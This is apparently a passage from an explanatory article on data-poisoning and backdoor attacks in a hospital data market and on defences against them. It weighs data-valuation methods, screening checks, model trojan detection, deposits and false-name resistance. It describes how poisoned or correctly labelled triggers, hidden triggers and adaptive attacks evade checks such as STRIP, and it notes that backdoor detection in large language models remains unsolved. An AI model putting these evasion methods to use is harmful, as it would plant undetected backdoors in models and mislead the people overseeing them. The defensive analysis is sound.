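The distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of earth into a new shape as cheaply as possible. Each training example is a small pile that has to move onto the validation examples. Moving an image $x_t$ with label $y_t$ onto an image $x_v$ with label $y_v$ costs

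$$C = d(x_t, x_v) + c\,W(y_t, y_v)$$

Here $d$ is how different the two images are, as measured by a neural network that Just and colleagues trained on the validation set. $W$ is how far apart the two classes are, measured as the minimum cost of moving the training images labelled $y_t$ onto the validation images labelled $y_v$. The constant $c$ sets how much the labels count. The minimum total cost over all plans is called the class-wise Wasserstein distance. Under certain smoothness assumptions, it limits how much worse a model can do on the validation set than on its training data.

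Solving for the cheapest plan also gives a price $f_i$ for each of the $N$ training examples. The value of example $i$ is

$$-\left(f_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} f_j\right)$$

The term in brackets is the gradient, the rate at which the distance grows as example $i$ gets more weight and the others get less. Giving more weight to an example with a low value increases the distance between the training set and the validation set.

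Suppose that half of the validation images show healthy cells and half show diseased ones, and that the network places all healthy cells at 0 and all diseased cells at 10. Hospital C submits 50 honest images of each kind, plus one diseased cell with a square in the corner and the label "healthy". Let the distance between the classes be 10 and $c$ be 1. The honest images don't need to move. The poisoned one must move a distance of 10 to join either group, because it doesn't look like the healthy cells and its label doesn't match the diseased ones. Its value is −10, and each honest image has a value of 0.1. This works even if no validation image contains the square.

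In the main backdoor test, Just and colleagues put a square trigger on 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, or 5%, and labelled them all "airplane". They used 10,000 clean images for validation and removed training images in order of value, lowest first. The first 10,000 removed included at least 2,000 of the poisoned images. This means they also removed up to 8,000 clean training images, about 17% of the total, and left up to 500 poisoned ones. That could be more than enough for a backdoor, since Truong and colleagues needed only about 60 with their wave pattern.

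They also retrained the model on the remaining images and plotted how often the trigger still worked. The attack began to weaken early with LAVA, but only after they had removed more than 13,000 images with the other methods. One of these was KNN-Shapley, which estimates Shapley values with a simple classifier that copies the labels of the most similar training images. It was the only Shapley method they could run at this scale, and it found the poisoned images much more slowly than LAVA. They compared LAVA with fuller Shapley estimates on only 2,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned, and LAVA was faster and found bad data more effectively.

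A second test blended a cartoon cat into 1,764 photographs of traffic signs. All of them were among the 5,000 images with the lowest values, while under KNN-Shapley it took about the 11,000 lowest-valued images to include them all.

A distance that ranks images well can still be a poor basis for paying hospitals. In the small example, the poisoned image adds about 0.1 to the distance, but it would have added only 0.001 if C had submitted 10,000 honest images instead of 100. A backdoor needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples however large the dataset is, so a large hospital paid according to this distance would lose very little for poisoning its data. The ranking is more useful for deciding which images to inspect.

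Correctly labelled poison is harder to find. Just and colleagues blended one picture of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs and left the labels alone, so that the model would mistake that cat for a frog. This isn't a backdoor, because no trigger would make the model mistake other pictures for frogs. To find 40 of the 50, they had to remove 11,000 images, or 22% of the dataset. In the hospital example, a real healthy cell with faint changes might be at 0.5 instead of 0, which is hardly more than the ordinary variation between cells. Just and colleagues acknowledge that poison designed to resemble clean data could defeat their method.

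In the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, the poisoned images resemble another class as represented by the network the attacker designed them for. A mediator might catch them by measuring distance with that same network, but might miss them with a different one.

LAVA would also penalise some honest hospitals. It gives low values to images with strong noise, so it would penalise a hospital with a poor microscope, and probably one with cell types that the validation set lacks. It also depends on the classes looking different. Just and colleagues found 94% of the deer they had mixed into the "truck" class among the first 500 images they removed, but less than half of the cats they had mixed into the "dog" class. A backdoor that makes a model mistake one cell type for a similar one would therefore be harder to detect.

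### A cheaper distance that needs fewer clean images

Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, replaced the transport plan with average similarities. Let $k(x, x')$ be close to 1 for two similar images and close to 0 for two very different ones. With $m$ validation images, the score of training image $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i, x_j^{\text{val}}) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} k(x_i, x_j^{\text{train}})$$

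An image gets a positive score if it resembles the validation images more than it resembles the rest of the training data. A second term checks the label. A classifier trained on the clean images predicts the class, and the image loses points if its submitted label disagrees. (One formula in the paper drops the minus sign from this term, which would reward wrong labels.)

This could reveal some correctly labelled poison, because many images with the same trigger may resemble each other more than they resemble anything in the validation set. But honest images of a type that is more common in the pool than in the validation set can also get negative scores. Suppose $k$ is 1 for two cells of the same type and 0 otherwise. If a rare type makes up 2% of the validation set and 10% of the pool, each honest image of it scores $0.02 - 0.10 = -0.08$.

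Zhu and colleagues tested KAIROS with 10,000 training examples and a separate set of only 300 clean ones. In one test, 3% of the CIFAR-10 images had a *BadNets* trigger. In another, 10% of a set of news articles had a writing style as the trigger and were correctly labelled. In both tests, KAIROS ranked the poisoned examples lower than the other methods did, and LAVA did poorly. With poison like the blended frogs, LAVA was slightly better at first.

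LAVA did poorly on *BadNets* triggers, which seems to conflict with the good results Just and colleagues got with a square trigger. The number of clean images may explain the difference, since Just and colleagues used 10,000 and Zhu and colleagues used 300. In a separate test on film reviews with added noise, LAVA needed 9,000 clean examples to match the accuracy KAIROS reached with 30. A group of hospitals is much more likely to have 300 spare images with reliable labels than 10,000.

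The writing-style test is the best evidence here that a distance can reveal correctly labelled poison. However, a tenth of the articles contained the trigger, which is more than a careful attacker would use. The test also measured how early the poison appeared in the ranking, not whether a model trained on the remaining articles would still have the backdoor.

### Finding the trigger inside an image

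Sun, Shen and Kwon (2024), in *2D-OOB*, gave a value to each pixel of an image, or each entry in a table, instead of one value to the whole example. They trained 1,000 small decision trees, each on a random sample of the examples and a random subset of the features. To value a pixel in an image, they took the trees that used that pixel but hadn't trained on that image. The pixel's value was the share of those trees that predicted the image's label.

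Suppose an attacker has put a square on a picture of a bird and labelled it "cat". Trees that aren't given the square's pixels tend to predict "bird", which counts as wrong. Trees that are given them have learned from other poisoned pictures to associate the square with "cat", so their predictions count as right. The pixels in the square therefore get high values. This makes them easy to locate, but a mediator who paid by these values would also be rewarding the trigger.

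Sun and colleagues tested this on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 1,000 training images for each pair. They added a square to 15% of the images in one class and relabelled those images as the other class. They ranked the pixels within each poisoned image by value. The method's rankings scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.83 for an earlier method based on Shapley values.

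The search covered only images already known to be poisoned, so a mediator would first need another way to find suspicious images. All the poisoned images also had wrong labels. If the label is correct, trees can predict it from the bird itself, and the square should stand out less. With a hidden trigger, there is no square in the training image to find. The method does little harm to honest hospitals if the mediator uses it only on images that are already suspicious.

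### Adding triggered images to the validation set

Why not fix the coverage problem directly, by putting triggered images with correct labels into the validation set? Suppose C's backdoor works on every image with a blue square, and the mediator happens to add a blue square to 5% of its validation images. Models trained without C's data ignore the square. Models trained with C's data assign all those images to one cell type, which is correct for a tenth of them if the ten types are equally common. C's Shapley value then changes by

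$$-0.05\left[\tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.70) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.62) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.76)\right] = -0.032$$

Each number in parentheses is the clean accuracy of one of C's coalitions minus 0.10. At £10,000 per percentage point, C loses £32,000.

If the mediator had used yellow circles and the backdoor responded only to blue squares, C would have lost nothing. The mediator has many possible triggers to guess from. A three-by-three patch of black or white pixels can take 512 forms and fit in 900 places on a 32-by-32-pixel image, which gives 460,800 triggers without counting colours, faint waves or larger patches. A backdoor may respond to marks that resemble its trigger, so the mediator wouldn't have to try every one. But if it divided the 5% evenly among ten triggers and only one worked, C's loss would fall to £3,200. C can also choose its trigger with the likely tests in mind.

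Random noise makes honest data harder to value, though it might seem like a more general test. If a tenth of the validation images were so noisy that every model could only guess, each hospital's Shapley value would fall by a tenth. A would lose about £31,000, and B and C about £22,000 each. The mediator could correct for this by raising the price, because every hospital loses the same proportion.

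Milder noise has less even effects. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, a study from July 2026, examined them with KNN-Shapley, in which the training examples nearest to each validation example receive credit. Noise moves the validation example and so changes which training examples are nearest. For validation examples close to the boundary between two classes, helpful and harmful contributions tend to cancel, which pushes values towards zero. For those far from the boundary, noise mainly reduces the number of training examples that keep a positive value.

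The study proposes a correction that treats these two groups separately. It rescales the values to match their spread on a clean validation set, then shifts them until the share of positive values is the same as before. On one synthetic and six real datasets, this brought the values much closer to the clean ones. The study didn't test triggered images, and the correction might work badly with them. If triggered images rightly gave poisoned data negative values, restoring the original share of positive values could cancel part of the penalty.

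### Screening the data before paying

The mediator could instead keep its payment rule and pay only for data that pass a separate safety check. In the market that Song and colleagues simulated, one filter determined both which updates to use and which sellers to pay. With separate steps, the mediator can at least reject a backdoored dataset without treating every unusual one as worthless.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that needs no clean images. The mediator first trains a model on the suspect data, then multiplies the pixel values of each training image by each whole number from 2 to 12. This brightening usually changes the model's prediction for an ordinary image, but a strong trigger can keep the prediction the same. This simple version fails if the trigger fades in the brighter image, or if an ordinary object remains recognisable. Pal and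 colleagues therefore also search for the part of the image where the trigger has its effect, and test that part. The check assumes that the trigger survives the brightening and is present in the training images, so it may miss hidden triggers.

They poisoned 10% of the training images in each of the following tests, removed every image that the check flagged, and retrained the model:

| Data and attack | Poison found | Clean images flagged | Attack success before and after | Accuracy before and after |
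|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *BadNets* | 100% | 15.6% | 100% → 0.5% | 88.4% → 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 99.6% | 14.3% | 99.3% → 2.6% | 89.4% → 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, slight warping | 87.9% | 11.3% | 98.5% → 32.9% | 88.2% → 79.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, blended picture | 93.5% | 0.3% | 99.6% → 89.3% | 62.0% → 62.6% |

The second row is encouraging because the defence worked even though the poisoned images had correct labels. In the last row, the check found nearly all the poisoned images and flagged very few clean ones, but the few poisoned images it missed were enough to keep the backdoor working.

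On CIFAR-10, the check also removed many clean images, and accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. In the hospital example, that drop would leave £60,000 to £90,000 less to share. It would also be hard to tell which hospital supplied the poisoned images. If the check flags 12% of clean images and all poisoned ones, an honest hospital would have 12% of its images flagged, and a hospital with 1% poison would have about 13% flagged.

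### Attackers who know about the screening

A hospital that expects its data to be checked can design its poison to pass the check. Pal and colleagues tested one such attack, which poisons only 0.3% of the training images and makes them look like clean ones in the network's internal representation. STRIP is an older check that looks for images whose predictions stay unusually certain when mixed with other images. It had scored above 0.98 on five standard attacks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.14 on this attack. Three other checks also scored below 0.5. Pal and colleagues' own check scored 0.90, and it still worked when they redesigned a trigger to defeat it. It scored only 0.58 against a different attack, which changes features of the whole image.

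More recent work supports the same conclusion. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks weaken three well-known checks, including STRIP, by making poisoned inputs behave more like clean ones. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a check that uses a general-purpose image model to find examples with surprising labels. When the attacker used fainter triggers and hid random parts of them, the check missed many poisoned images, mostly those with weak triggers. It still caught most of the images with strong triggers.

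Few defences have faced such tests. In a 2025 survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues found that researchers rarely tested defences against attacks with correct labels and almost never against attackers who knew about the defence. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments, the defences did substantially worse on harder images and against stealthier attacks. They also found that researchers often report too little about how a defence behaves when there is no attack, which a mediator needs to know to work out how often honest hospitals would lose their pay.

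### Testing the trained models

A mediator can also look for a backdoor in the model. The method in *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) needs only the model and a small set of clean images. For each image, it computes a small change that makes the model misclassify that image, adds the same change to the other images, and counts how often the model's answer changes. In an ordinary model, the change tends to work only on the image it was computed for, but in a backdoored model it is often close to the trigger and so works on many images.

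Huster and Ekwedike trained one type of network on small pictures of clothing, once without a backdoor and once with each of four triggers. The answers changed 8% of the time in the clean network and between 30% and 81% of the time in the backdoored networks. Accuracy on clean images was between 90% and 92% for all five. The test gives the mediator information that a validation score lacks. The mediator doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, but does have to guess what kind to look for. Huster and Ekwedike assumed that the trigger is a small change that rarely occurs naturally, and they needed a different search for photo filters, which alter every pixel.

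*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a programme of research on detecting backdoors that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2019. Some teams looked for unusual patterns in a model's weights. This was fast and worked best on small models when the team had other models for comparison. Other teams tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model, which took much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach. Methods that worked for images often failed for text. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They did not cover the search for poisoned examples in a dataset.

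The Shapley calculation already requires a model for every coalition, and testing these models would help a mediator trace a backdoor to its source. If a test flags the four models trained with C's data and none of the three trained without it, the backdoor probably came from C. With 20 hospitals, the mediator could test the models from a selection of coalitions.

An honest hospital could produce the same evidence. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, and that attackers might exploit these as they would deliberate ones. If C's slides had the faint blue edge described earlier, a test could flag every model trained with C's data. A rule that withheld payment whenever a test found a trigger would then penalise C for how it prepares its slides.

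### Training again on trusted data

If the mediator has a trusted set of clean images, it can train the finished model on them for a little longer. Truong and colleagues tried this with a clean set a quarter of the size of the poisoned one. The backdoors became much less effective without any loss of accuracy, but one of the three types of network still gave the attacker's answer on almost 20% of images with a black square. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody can yet be certain they have removed a backdoor completely.

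Cleaning the model protects its users more than it changes the payments. If the mediator calculates the rewards first and cleans only the final model, C still receives its full reward. But C has less reason to add a backdoor that probably won't survive, and honest hospitals lose nothing.

Cleaning every coalition's model before calculating the rewards would be much worse for honest hospitals. Suppose the clean images alone give an accuracy of 0.50, and the full pool still reaches 0.86. The gain that the hospitals share would fall from 0.76 to 0.36, or from £760,000 to £360,000. The clean images also have to be separate from the validation set, because the mediator can't fairly score a model on its training images.

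### Deposits and delayed payment

A backdoor may go unnoticed through months of use, so the mediator could hold back part of the payment or ask each hospital for a deposit. Data markets have similar arrangements for other purposes. *DEXO* (2025) proposes a market for data from phones and connected devices in which buyers can get a refund if the data don't meet the promised specifications. In *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for valuing data privately before a sale, both sides put down deposits that they can lose if they break the rules of the valuation. Neither design makes the refund or deposit depend on a test for backdoors, so doing that for the hospitals is only a proposal.

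We can work out roughly what it would require. Let $F$ be the amount at stake, $d$ the probability that the mediator detects a real backdoor in time, and $a$ the probability that it wrongly accuses an honest hospital. If the backdoor is worth $b$ to C and doesn't affect its reward, the deposit deters C when

$$(d - a)\,F > b$$

Suppose the mediator holds a £100,000 deposit from each hospital, detects 30% of backdoors and wrongly accuses 5% of honest hospitals. C expects to lose an extra £25,000 by adding a backdoor, so it won't add one for a benefit of £20,000. If C adapts its poison and halves the detection rate to 15%, the expected extra loss falls to £10,000, which is less than the benefit. Every honest hospital expects to lose £5,000 to false accusations. A larger deposit would deter more attackers but also increase that cost, and a small hospital might not be able to afford it.

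The contract would also have to define a backdoor. The mediator will rarely be able to collect if the definition requires proof of intent, but hospitals with blue-edged slides may be reluctant to join without that requirement.

### Duplicated data and false identities

Some rules that make data valuation harder to cheat address a different problem, in which a contributor splits its data between several accounts to be paid more. Suppose that hospital A's and hospital B's data are worthless separately and worth £300,000 together. Under the Shapley value, each hospital gets £150,000. If A divides its data between two accounts, and the data has no value unless all three accounts contribute, each account gets £100,000, so A gets £200,000. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no rule can pay exact Shapley values to the registered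 accounts and also prevent this kind of gain in every case.

Their remedy groups data that appear to be copies or close variants of each other and keeps one representative of each group. It computes semivalues for the groups instead of the accounts, then divides each group's value among the accounts that contributed to it. They tested this with eight simulated sources. The table shows the dishonest source's total pay relative to what it would have earned honestly:

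| What the source does | Shapley value by account | Similar data grouped | True owners known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Adds copies and uses several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Submits wrong labels | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Grouping similar data removes the profit from copying, but it doesn't help when a source splits its data without copying, because the parts don't resemble each other. In that case the mediator needs evidence of who owns each account, such as the business registration that Sim and colleagues assume. Grouping too loosely can hurt honest sources by merging data they collected independently. With a loose threshold, the source that split its data earned 1.84 times its honest pay, more than with no grouping.

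The row for wrong labels shows why these rules don't stop backdoors. The source earned 43% less because its labels made the model worse, and the grouping made no difference. If C uses one account and submits no copies, the mediator trains every coalition's model on the same data as before and pays the ordinary semivalue. A backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged would then not affect C's pay. Burnat and Davidson didn't test such a backdoor, but this follows from how they calculate payments.

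Identity checks would at least stop the operator in Song and colleagues' simulation, who needed several sellers to deliver a backdoor without losing pay. Grouping might also merge copies of the same poisoned image, but C can put its square on many different cells. Even exact copies may affect the final model, because Burnat and Davidson group the data only to calculate payments, and a mediator could still train it on everything the hospitals sent.
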